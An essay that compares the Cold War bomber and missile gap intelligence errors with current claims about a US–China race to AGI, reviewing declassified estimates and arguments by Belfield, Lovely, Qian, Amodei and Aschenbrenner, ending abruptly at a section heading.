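# The missile gap comparison in the debate over a US–China race to AGI

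## The bomber gap and the missile gap: what was claimed and what was there

The missile gap was the mistaken belief, common in Washington from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. ICBMs are rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. A similar belief about long-range bombers, the bomber gap, had arisen and faded a few years earlier. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use both episodes as a warning against what they call the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and that the winner gains a decisive advantage. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though definitions vary in ways that matter. The evidence in the 1950s concerned airfields,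 factories and launch pads, whereas much of the evidence in the present argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Presidents received the 1950s evidence through National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgements of the US intelligence agencies, with dissents in footnotes. The government has since declassified many of these estimates, so readers can check what the agencies claimed against what they later found.

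### Bombers

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy long-range jet bomber, the M-4 (NATO called it the Bison), over an air show in Moscow. American attachés counted more of them than Washington had expected. By the usual account, they counted some planes twice because the pilots circled around out of sight and flew over again. Because the Soviets seemed able to show so many so early, American analysts inferred that they already had a production line running and would have a fleet within a few years.

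Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* applies the bomber and missile gaps to AI. It reports that from 1954 to 1957 US intelligence agencies put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, while the United States built its own bomber fleet up to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

In July 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2, a spy plane that cruised above the reach of Soviet fighters, over the western Soviet Union. Its photographs of bomber bases ended the scare by showing far fewer bombers than the US Air Force had described, and the agencies cut their forecasts. By February 1960 they expected 135 heavy bombers in Soviet long-range units that summer, 150 a year later and a slow decline after that, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). Army intelligence expected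 125, falling to 75. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) put the June 1961 total at about 150, including tankers and both types of Soviet heavy bomber, the M-4 and the Bear.

In 1960 the Soviet Union had about 1,100 medium bombers, suited mainly to targets in Europe and around the Soviet borders. Analysts noted in June 1961 that the Soviets had historically spent more on weapons for the Eurasian land mass and had made only a limited investment in heavy bombers. This is a good explanation of why the claimed bomber gap did not appear.

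Belfield adds that design flaws kept the M-4 from reaching the continental United States. That may be true of the M-4, but in 1961 the agencies still estimated that about 200 Soviet bombers of all types could reach North America and return home in an initial attack, and Air Force intelligence put the number at 300. Soviet bombers could therefore do the United States terrible harm, but the Soviet Union had never had a lead in them.

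### Missiles

The missile story, by contrast, begins with a real Soviet lead. On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union fired a long-range rocket from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and within days Moscow announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October another rocket from the same site put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November and, by the Soviet account, weighed 1,120 pounds. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) calculated that a large two-stage rocket of the kind that might have launched it could also carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. That was far enough to reach every important target in the United States from well inside Soviet territory. The United States did not successfully test an ICBM until 28 November 1958.

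Four days after the launch of Sputnik 2, a panel commissioned by President Eisenhower gave him a secret study of American defences, known as the Gaither Report. It warned that the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), on which the American threat of retaliation then rested, could soon be almost defenceless against a surprise missile attack. Belfield dates the official claim of a missile gap to this report. Bombers sit on a small number of known airfields, and an ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive. If only one side had enough missiles, it might destroy most of the other's bombers on the ground and escape retaliation, or threaten to do so.

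In December 1957, US analysts judged that Soviet ICBM development had an extremely high priority and was perhaps already a crash programme. They expected trained Soviet troops to have their first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. In August 1958, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* moved the schedule back slightly, to ten in 1959, 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962.

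Daniel Ellsberg, who joined the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1958, remembers that year as the high point of the scare. RAND was a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), which Belfield quotes at length, Ellsberg recalls the Air Force and the CIA predicting several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 if Moscow made a crash effort. The agencies' agreed written estimate for the end of 1959 was lower, at ten or more missiles but fewer than 100. Ellsberg may have been reading Air Force papers, which gave higher figures.

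The estimates then became more cautious in tone, but the numbers stayed large. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a November 1959 estimate by the intelligence agencies that the State Department has since published, described the Soviet test programme as orderly and not a crash effort. The agencies had no proof that series production had begun and no evidence of a working launch site, but they advised the government to assume a first operational force by 1 January 1960 "for planning purposes". The February 1960 estimate forecast the number of missiles ready on launchers: 35 in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961, 250 to 350 in mid-1962 and 350 to 450 in mid-1963. Air Force intelligence argued for 385 for 1962 and 640 for 1963.

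By August 1960 the US agencies could no longer agree on a single estimate of Soviet launchers. The US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three illustrative Soviet programmes, which would reach 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, chose 400, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and the Navy chose 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff favoured figures between 400 and 700.

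During the 1960 presidential campaign, Senator John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration for letting the Soviet Union get ahead. His critics have often implied that he knew the charge was false. The August estimate makes that harder to maintain, at least for the summer. An honest briefer could have told him that the evidence was thin and the intelligence agencies were split, but not that the US government believed there was no gap. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that he had found no gap, and the White House hastily disowned the remark. Yet in June the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers.

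The missile gap estimates collapsed in September 1961. US U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers, but that August the US recovered the first film from Corona, its first photographic reconnaissance satellite, and later flights improved the coverage. In the estimate of 21 September 1961, reproduced in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), analysts reported that they had positively identified three ICBM complexes in the previous three months, all under construction, and possibly a fourth. Censors have blacked out how they did so. The analysts cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers and expected little growth for months.

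The table gives successive figures for Soviet ICBMs on launchers. The last row is the closest to a count. The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 row come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a memorandum that an official wrote in May 1961.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: main figure | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1961: Army and Navy | Mid-1963: main figure | Mid-1963: Air Force |
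|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | no separate figure | no separate figure | none | none |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | no separate figure | 75–125 | 250 |

The main estimate for 1961 fell roughly tenfold in nineteen months. The September analysts were confident that they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the likely deployment areas, so even their range included a few launchers that nobody had seen.

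Kennedy's officials decided to make the new picture public. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that the United States could absorb a Soviet first strike and still strike back with at least as much as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. Ellsberg helped with the speech and later regretted it. Belfield follows Ellsberg in suggesting that it humiliated the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, four days after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and that the "immediate response" included the largest nuclear test ever, on 30 October. The humiliation is plausible, but the dates are a problem for the claim about the test. The September estimate already contains a note on Soviet statements about a 100-megaton weapon, so Moscow was evidently advertising a very large bomb a month before Gilpatric spoke.

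### "Exactly four"

In his memoir, Ellsberg writes that the new estimate of 1961 showed the Soviets with four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in the north-west, against about forty American ones. The Soviet figure is the best-known number from the episode, though it isn't in the table. Belfield and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* both repeat it, and both draw advice about AI from the story.

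Belfield is wrong to tie the figure of four to the estimate of 7 June 1961. In that estimate, the CIA and its partner agencies gave 50 to 100 launchers. The closest their text comes to four is a minimum of "two to four" operational site-complexes, each of which would probably have held four or six launchers. Only the Army and the Navy, which estimated a "few", were close to Ellsberg's figure.

The September estimate fits better, though still loosely. The analysts then thought that Plesetsk was a working complex for the first Soviet ICBM, but they had no clear evidence of how many launchers it had. They thought there might be "as few as two", but that "four or more is also possible". At the low end of their range of 10 to 25, they allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers, some at the test range and some at an operational complex, "perhaps Plesetsk". At the high end, they allowed for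 a few complexes they had missed. The Navy's intelligence chief thought that the evidence as a whole pointed against any ICBMs at Plesetsk.

So four is a defensible guess at the number of missiles on launchers at one site, and the US State Department's text gives it only as a possibility. Ellsberg may have seen other material, heard the number in a briefing, or remembered the low case as the finding. A higher number would change little of his argument, because ten or even twenty-five missiles would also have been useless for a disarming attack against an American arsenal of about forty ICBMs and hundreds of bombers. But the popular version makes the intelligence of 1961 look far more exact than it was. The officials who wrote the estimate were working with a range and with open dissents, which matters to anyone who uses the popular version as an example of good evidence.

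### How the analysts went wrong

Most of the steps that led to the error were reasonable ones, taken singly.

The missile gap started from a lack of information. The United States could monitor the Soviet test range, where it detected nearly every launch from late 1957 and had logged about 35 generally successful ICBM firings by June 1961. It had very little information about missile activity elsewhere. In an annex on method, the CIA (1961) explained that its analysts had good information on bomber production and on which units flew which aircraft, but for missiles they relied much more on indirect evidence and their ideas about Soviet military thinking. In August 1960 they could not identify any Soviet unit training on ICBMs or any launch site away from the test range.

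The analysts used Soviet capacity instead. The figures of 10, 100 and 500 missiles in the 1957 and 1958 estimates were based on how fast Soviet industry could produce missiles, finish launch sites and train crews if it tried. A footnote in the August 1958 estimate warned that the analysts had picked the numbers arbitrarily to measure capacity, and that they did not represent "an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". The numbers were repeated more widely than the warning. The main text also encouraged readers to treat the numbers as a forecast, because in the paragraph that carries the footnote the agencies wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force at the earliest practicable date.

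The 1960 forecasts also depended on a judgement about how many missiles Moscow would want. The CIA and the other agencies said in February that this judgement was the critical feature of their estimate. They based it partly on a calculation of how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to destroy, in one salvo, the bomber bases and missile sites that the US planned to have, assuming a certain accuracy and reliability for the Soviet missile. In August they repeated this kind of calculation and admitted that the results, which depended heavily on the inputs, varied too widely to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals. The method also reflected a good deal of American thinking. In November 1959 the analysts, short of direct intelligence, had given considerable weight to US experience with guided missiles, which is close to what critics call mirror-imaging.

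Air Force intelligence had the strongest theory of Soviet wants and drew the highest numbers from it. Its chief held that Moscow was seeking "decisive military superiority", enough either to dictate to the United States or to destroy it as a world power, and that it would not settle for mere deterrence. Since he also believed that Soviet industry could build the force, he saw no reason why it would not. (The Air Force would also operate America's own ICBMs.)

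Khrushchev claimed to be turning out missiles like sausages. The analysts were not naive about Soviet propaganda, but they had reason to give his boasts some weight. In December 1957 the CIA and its partners noted that past Soviet announcements of this kind had generally rested on real performance or assured capability, and the ICBM test and the satellites had been real. In November 1959 they wrote that there had been ample time to begin series production, "as implied by Soviet claims". Khrushchev's true claims about tests had made his false claims about production easier to believe. By June 1961 the analysts recognized that the Soviets had begun to exploit their missiles politically before they had any in service, and had impressed many people with a strength they did not yet have.

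The error lasted because of how analysts handled evidence against it. Through 1958 the Soviets tested far fewer ICBMs than the agencies had predicted. After four successful flights between January and May, there was one probable failure in July and then nothing. The Director of Central Intelligence ordered a re-examination, which produced the United States Intelligence Board's *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958). The Board admitted that the intelligence community had been wrong to expect a high rate of test firing, but concluded that the Soviets had probably planned the slow rate. It ruled out a first force in 1958 and moved the likely date to late 1959, but otherwise left the estimate nearly unchanged. It also said that any of the programmes leading to 500 missiles would so far have involved too little activity for American intelligence to detect, so finding no such activity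 was consistent with its estimate.

The CIA's member of the committee went further. The only reasonable explanation he could find for the drop in testing was that the Soviets were sending missiles from the prototype line to troops in the field, though he granted that there was no hard evidence either way.

### The Army and the Navy

The Army and Navy intelligence chiefs took the same lack of observed missile sites as a sign that the Soviets had few missiles. In an August 1960 footnote, the Army's chief complained that much of the direct evidence consisted of negative indications, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The June 1961 estimate contains the fullest statement of their argument, directly before the Air Force's opposing one.

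They noted that the first Soviet ICBM weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas. Crews could not store its fuel in the rocket, and every launch site needed a railway line. Building many such sites would have been a huge job, and they thought American intelligence would have noticed. They also noted that in other missile programmes the Soviets had always built a trial launch site at the test range before or alongside the first operational ones, but no trial site for the ICBM had begun to appear until 1960, and concluded that little, if any, deployment had taken place.

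The Air Force chief attributed the same absence to Soviet secrecy. He argued that with only partial coverage of the country, nobody could expect to find more than a small portion of the sites. He claimed to have identified 10 to 15 complexes and had about 20 more areas under study, and he added that if some of these turned out to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly be found to replace them. It is hard to see what discovery could have counted against that position, whereas one good photograph of a finished launch complex where the Army and Navy expected none would have disproved their view.

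The majority estimate of 50 to 100 launchers fell in the middle. The CIA and its partners thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four launch complexes. They then used their sense of the programme's tempo to judge how many they had probably missed, and arrived at a total of 10 to 15, with several launchers at each. Most of the estimated Soviet force in June 1961 therefore consisted of launchers at complexes for which analysts lacked good evidence.

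The Bulletin says that officials sidelined the Army and Navy dissents. That is fair if it means that the dissents did not set the headline number and that the public never heard of them. Inside the government, they appeared in long footnotes on the first pages and in their own section further in, and the main figure moved towards them with every revision after February 1960. The dissenters were only partly right. They too expected the Soviet force to grow quickly, to between 100 and 200 launchers by mid-1963. They called this a prudent projection, but it was above the range that the agencies settled on in September. And if Ellsberg's four missiles were at Plesetsk, the Navy was wrong about the only site where there were missiles to find.

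The State Department's intelligence chief raised a different and sound objection. He argued in June 1961 that when the evidence is this uncertain, a president needs to know the largest force that could be there as well as the probable one. He put the largest at 200 launchers. An official who must guard against a surprise attack has reason to ask for that number, but the mistake is to treat it as an estimate of the probable force.

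### Why the Soviet force was small

Ellsberg thought the collapse of the missile gap virtually demolished the premise that the Soviets were bent on conquest as Hitler had been. They could have built many more missiles in the years after their first test but had not. He reasoned that the years from 1959 to 1962 were their one chance to disarm the United States by surprise, and Khrushchev had let it go.

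The analysts of September 1961 thought the force was small because the Soviets were waiting for a better missile. In their view, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first-generation missiles and to press on with a smaller one that would be easier to handle. Work on a complex for the new missile had begun at Yur'ya in the autumn of 1959. The analysts still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and they forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963.

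The two explanations can partly be reconciled, because a government can want a large missile force eventually without wanting to strike first. The timing is the best evidence of what the Soviets wanted. In February 1960 the CIA and the other agencies judged that 1961 would be the Soviet Union's most favourable moment, because after that the Americans would have missiles in hardened sites that were much more difficult to destroy. A leadership planning a disarming blow would have preferred hundreds of clumsy missiles in 1961 to hundreds of good ones in 1964. The Soviets chose to wait for better ones, perhaps as much because of cost and engineering as restraint. Their choice is strong evidence against the Air Force's view of Soviet aims in those years, but much weaker evidence about whether Moscow meant to catch up. The missiles it was preparing to build at Yur'ya suggest that it did.

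## The case that fear of Chinese AI is a new missile gap

Haydn Belfield addressed his 2022 essay to people already worried about AI. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety researchers discussed strategy. Most of these readers thought a race to build AGI would be dangerous, but Belfield feared they would help start one anyway.

*Are you really in a race?* uses "AGI gap" for the belief that an opponent has a non-negligible chance (more than 10 per cent) of reaching AGI first. People who believed this would call for a sprint, a crash national programme to get a technology before a rival does. The paper puts a sprint's peak spending at 0.4 per cent of GDP, the share that the wartime atomic bomb project and the Apollo moon programme reached, or about $84 billion a year in 2022. It describes the most likely sprint as an American project, perhaps with close allies, driven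 by fear of a Chinese one. If the Chinese project did not exist, the American one would only bring AGI forward while its safety problems were still unsolved.

Belfield's "gap" is looser than the 1950s one, which a count of missiles could refute. Showing that China trails would not refute an AGI gap, because a rival that is well behind can still have more than a 10 per cent chance of finishing first. Evidence that China was not trying to build AGI would come much closer to refuting it.

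Belfield mainly draws an uncomfortable comparison between his readers and the analysts at RAND, and he mentions China only briefly. Daniel Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND. He and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals or the president did, and he did not join the generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. Belfield had heard people in AI safety make the same remark about pensions. The likeness helps explain how a false belief could last among very able people working on the same problem. It is not evidence that a particular fear is false, because people who are right about a danger also work long hours and worry about it.

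### Belfield's three lessons

Belfield's main lesson is that experts should be highly confident a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He lists signs to look for: leading researchers who stop publishing, the location and use of computing power, government spending, and whatever spies and open sources can learn about officials and scientists. American analysts lacked this kind of evidence of actual activity in 1957.

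Signs such as vanishing scientists point to a Manhattan Project. But according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's AI comes from technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, most of which let anyone download their best models. A country could get close to the frontier that way without a sprint, and an observer who watched only for those signs would miss it.

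Belfield also urges caution about secrecy. Officials kept the 1961 estimate that ended the missile gap from the public by classifying it above Top Secret. People who fear losing a security clearance tend to conform, and Belfield, drawing on Ellsberg, adds that secrets are glamorous because those who read them feel they know what is really going on. "My clearances had been my undoing," Ellsberg wrote. But the spy planes and satellites that exposed the error were also secret, so the harm came from restricting who could see the results.

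Belfield also advises scientists not to give up their power too easily. A government needs experts to argue for a sprint and then to carry it out, and they can refuse at either stage. One reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists can decline to join in when others talk up a race, and can leave, or threaten to leave, once the reason for a project has gone. He also thought that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, and noted that the United States did not slow its ICBM programme between 1960 and 1962. If he is right, information about a rival is most useful at the start, when there is least of it.

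### A caution, not a base rate

Readers questioned how much two stories could prove. Christian Ruhl, who was then finishing a report on autonomous weapons, saw some hindsight bias in the essay. He wrote that the Soviet Union seemed poised to dominate in rockets at the time of Sputnik, and that scepticism is not obviously the right response when an adversary's intentions are very uncertain. He preferred to weigh the possible outcomes, including the one in which the worst fears are correct. Belfield agreed that what people did around 1957 to 1959 was defensible, but emphasized that the build-up continued after accurate information arrived.

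Another reader pointed out that the essay mentions cases of the opposite error, such as American officials' estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but draws no lesson from them. Belfield conceded that the essay would be inadequate as an argument for an overall pattern, that critics could fault him for selecting cases by their outcome, and that he had relied mainly on two books.

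He had not tried to establish how often fears of a race turn out to be false. He wanted a machine learning researcher who knew little history to remember the story one day and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" He did suggest that governments might overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them, because officials are paranoid and risk-averse and the arms industry profits from a frightening opponent. But he called this an open question that someone should research.

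Belfield's claim is modest and fairly easy to accept. His essay supports checking whether fear of China is justified, but it doesn't show that the fear is probably mistaken.

Ruhl and Belfield then co-wrote a short article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, published in July 2022. Ruhl's objection seems to have shaped it. They accept that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm, and they call the Chinese and Russian governments real threats. They call the error "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that fits badly with a state's actual security situation. They recommend collecting a great deal of intelligence and reading it soberly.

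They also argue that AI might be worse than missiles in this respect because software is harder to verify. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that an adversary can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that other countries may then spend heavily to match abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev's boasts about his missile production are a precedent. This worry now looks smaller than it did in 2022 for many Chinese models, because their developers have published the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download and test them. The worry still applies to anything a laboratory keeps private.

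Belfield and Ruhl also dismissed some of the "frothier warnings" about an AI gap with China on factual grounds. They wrote that the United States and its allies dominated the semiconductor supply chain, high-impact AI research and AI talent. In 2022 it was reasonable to infer a comfortable lead from these inputs, but that inference has since weakened. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

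Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also drawn the parallel. A newspaper essay in April 2024 quoted him using the phrase "bomber-missile gap". His career gives the comparison some authority, since he can hardly have been hostile to military AI. But the phrase alone does not show whether he meant that officials exaggerate China's capabilities or that they misjudge its intentions, so critics should not cite it as support for either claim.

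### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the critics a specific target. The top recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of that statement in the report, which had 793 pages and 344 endnotes. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections recommending an American race to build it, and nothing that supported Helberg's claim. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Reuters had carried the claim unchallenged in a 300-word story, which Lovely expected far more people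 to read than the report.

People who believe in a race often cite a 2017 plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Lovely noted that the plan aims for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which he converted to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. Market forecasters already expected $155 billion for China in 2030 and $224 billion for the United States. He concluded that Beijing was planning for normal industrial growth. By contrast, some forecasters think AGI could make income per person more than double every year. This is a fair reading of the plan, but the plan is weaker evidence of Beijing's aims in 2024, because officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT, when AGI was a remote idea to most governments.

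He also found errors that made him doubt the commission's grasp of the subject. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as a model. It defines AGI as systems as good as people across all kinds of mental work and, in the same sentence, as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This is the most serious error, because the two goals are very different and Congress could not have known which one it was paying for.

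Lovely compares the commission with the officials and politicians who announced the missile gap. In both cases, he writes, hawkish voices get amplified, sceptics get shut out, and unsupported claims about an adversary drive policy. He heard an echo of the phrase in a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who had just said at a Washington think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap". Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models.

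The commission's published evidence was, if anything, weaker than the evidence for the missile gap. The agencies of 1957 had real Soviet rocket launches to reason from, and by Lovely's account the commission printed nothing comparable about AGI. But Lovely has no counterpart to the estimate of September 1961, in which analysts looked and found few missiles. He shows that the commission gave the public no grounds for its claim, but a public report would leave out secret ones. He says outright that he is not claiming that China isn't rushing to build AGI.

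The closest thing to positive evidence is a comment he reprinted from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, relaying what Steve Hsu reported after meeting investors, researchers and officials in China. Hsu, a physicist who had long talked up Chinese science, found no Chinese Manhattan Project and nobody willing to spend a billion dollars on training one model without enthusiastic backing from the very top. Some of the people he met were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. This is a secondhand account of one traveller's impressions, and it predates DeepSeek's R1 model, which startled American investors in January 2025. But it describes a country that competes hard in AI without trying to reach AGI first, which is easy to miss when the competition is called a race.

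### Pacing, and how large a lead is enough

By the autumn of 2026 the dispute had shifted from whether to begin a sprint to whether American companies could slow down without falling behind. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for deliberately slowing frontier AI development to leave time for safety work. But he wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, because if they slowed any further, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

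For example, suppose the lead is six and a half months and Chinese developers keep to their present speed. If American laboratories stopped completely, the lead would be gone in six and a half months. If they worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of lead every month, so it would last thirteen months. The lead would run out sooner if Chinese developers sped up, and later if they depended on learning from American models. Three US agencies, including the FBI, alleged on 8 September that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

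In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Ben Vagle (2026), a law student at Stanford, argues that people who say pacing would let China "win the AI race" misread Beijing's capabilities. The claim he disputes resembles the original missile gap more closely than the one Lovely disputes. Like the 1957 claim, the claim that China would overtake a slower America is a forecast of what a rival could soon have. Vagle's argument is also easier to disprove than Belfield's, because claims about capabilities can be tested by measuring them.

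Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes an argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk that does not rest on the missile gap. She starts from Amodei's limit and asks how large a lead would satisfy the people who invoke it. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should tighten export controls and do more against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. With a larger lead, they said, America would be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, none of them seemed to have a clear answer. Judging by the policies, she thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better, and Amodei too wants it to be as large as possible. Nobody can ever reach such a goal, and she fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI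 development.

Amodei could reply that his rule does contain a number, since the size of the lead determines how long American companies can slow down. The rule does limit how much they can slow down, but it leaves open how much of the lead they should be willing to use, and a government that always wants a larger lead will use none of it.

Qian also asks why so many people think China is catching up when capability measures keep showing it months behind. She argues that they confuse the state of frontier models with the inputs to AI, which are talent, electricity and data. They also confuse it with commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion (the spread of a technology through an economy), which are all downstream of the models. People then mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capability, and a few examples for the whole picture. For instance, China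 generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that helps it little at the frontier while it lacks advanced chips to power.

For each supposed advantage, she asks whether it would change much at the frontier during a period of pacing. This is a better test than asking whether the advantage is real, because many real advantages take longer to have an effect than any pause would last. She argues that people fail to apply this test because they are anxious about losing to China and seize on whatever confirms the fear. That is harder to establish, since someone may want a larger lead simply because six months seems too thin a margin against an authoritarian rival, and no benchmark can show that this is irrational.

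### Four claims, and what happens to them if China is close

These writers make four separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The table shows who applies each claim to AI and how it would be affected if China were about six months behind. That assumption is realistic, since it is near the figure from 80,000 Hours and at the low end of the six to nine months given by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar.

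| Claim | Who makes it about AI | If China is about six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| US observers inflate China's capability | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Vagle, Qian | Much weaker |
| They imagine an intent to race | *Are you really in a race?* (as a possibility), Obsolete (as unproven) | Still possible, but it matters less |
| They ignore contrary evidence | Obsolete, Qian | Stands, and applies to the critics too |
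| Their fear speeds up the danger | *Are you really in a race?*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Obsolete | Stands, but no longer settles what to do |

The small gap between American and Chinese AI most weakens the comparison's claim about capability. In 1961 the supposed Soviet lead in missiles turned out to be a large American one, but an American lead of six months in AI is much smaller. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times. Critics can still correct anyone who thinks that China is ahead, but David Sacks does not think so. He argues that "every month counts" because the American lead is small, so showing that China is behind does not answer him. To do that, Vagle and Qian have to show that China could not make up six months while American companies slowed down. This requires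 a forecast, and the mistakes of the 1950s were mistakes in forecasting.

China could be close behind the United States without trying to reach AGI first, but its intent matters less if it is close. The Soviet Union could not have built a large missile force unless its leaders decided to. AI companies can reach dangerous capabilities while pursuing ordinary commercial ones, since a model that is very good at writing software may also be good at finding ways to break into it. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns and expects China to have one as good within months. If so, American officials would have a security problem even if Belfield and Lovely are right that Beijing has no AGI project.

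The complaint about ignored evidence concerns how people reason, so it doesn't depend on how close China is. The commission's report would still lack evidence for its claim even if China later turned out to be racing. The same standard applies to sceptics. Anyone who relied in 2022 on America's lead in chips and talent, and has not reconsidered since, is now ignoring evidence much as Air Force intelligence did. In the 1950s the Army and the Navy dissented in secret documents, but the benchmark results that Qian cites are public, so secrecy would not explain officials overlooking them.

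The remaining claim is that fear itself speeds up the danger. Belfield estimates that the missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. This is hard to accept for development, because his own timeline lists a failed American test in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet one and five months before the Gaither Report. So the scare did not start the American programme, although it may well have hurried and enlarged it.

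He has a better example of how one country's suspicion can create a threat. In the 1970s the Soviet Union broke the new treaty banning biological weapons and ran the largest such programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat. President Nixon had in fact shut down the American programme. If Beijing views American talk of a Manhattan Project with the same suspicion, it may begin the sprint that the commission said was already under way.

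Belfield had praised the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, for deflating talk of an AI race. In October 2022, a few months after his essay, the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing WIRED, traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Export controls are meant to slow a rival down, not to speed up one's own development, so this is not quite what Belfield feared. But people from the community he was addressing helped make AI a contest between states.

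If China were close behind, this mechanism could still operate, since two countries in a real race can also frighten each other into taking risks. But Belfield's conclusion would no longer follow. In his account, the United States gained nothing from the added danger because nobody was racing against it. Against a rival six months behind, going faster does have some benefit, so critics would have to argue that the benefit doesn't justify the danger.

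## The case that the race is real and the margin is small

How much the United States gains by going faster depends on what would happen if China got ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considered this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. He thought authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world and to control their own people totally.

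He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party could become a serious competitor as soon as it "wakes up to AGI", unless American laboratories greatly tightened their security. This is a claim about capacity, like the 1957 estimate's figures of 10, 100 and 500 missiles. A reader can accept it and still agree with Garrison Lovely that the commission gave no evidence of a Chinese dash for AGI.

Aschenbrenner also thought that every month of lead would matter for safety, because each side in a tight race would neglect caution for fear that the other would finish first. He wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to have time to be careful. Belfield had the same worry about tight races in 2022, but he wanted people to check whether the rival was racing at all.

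### How the claim reached the White House

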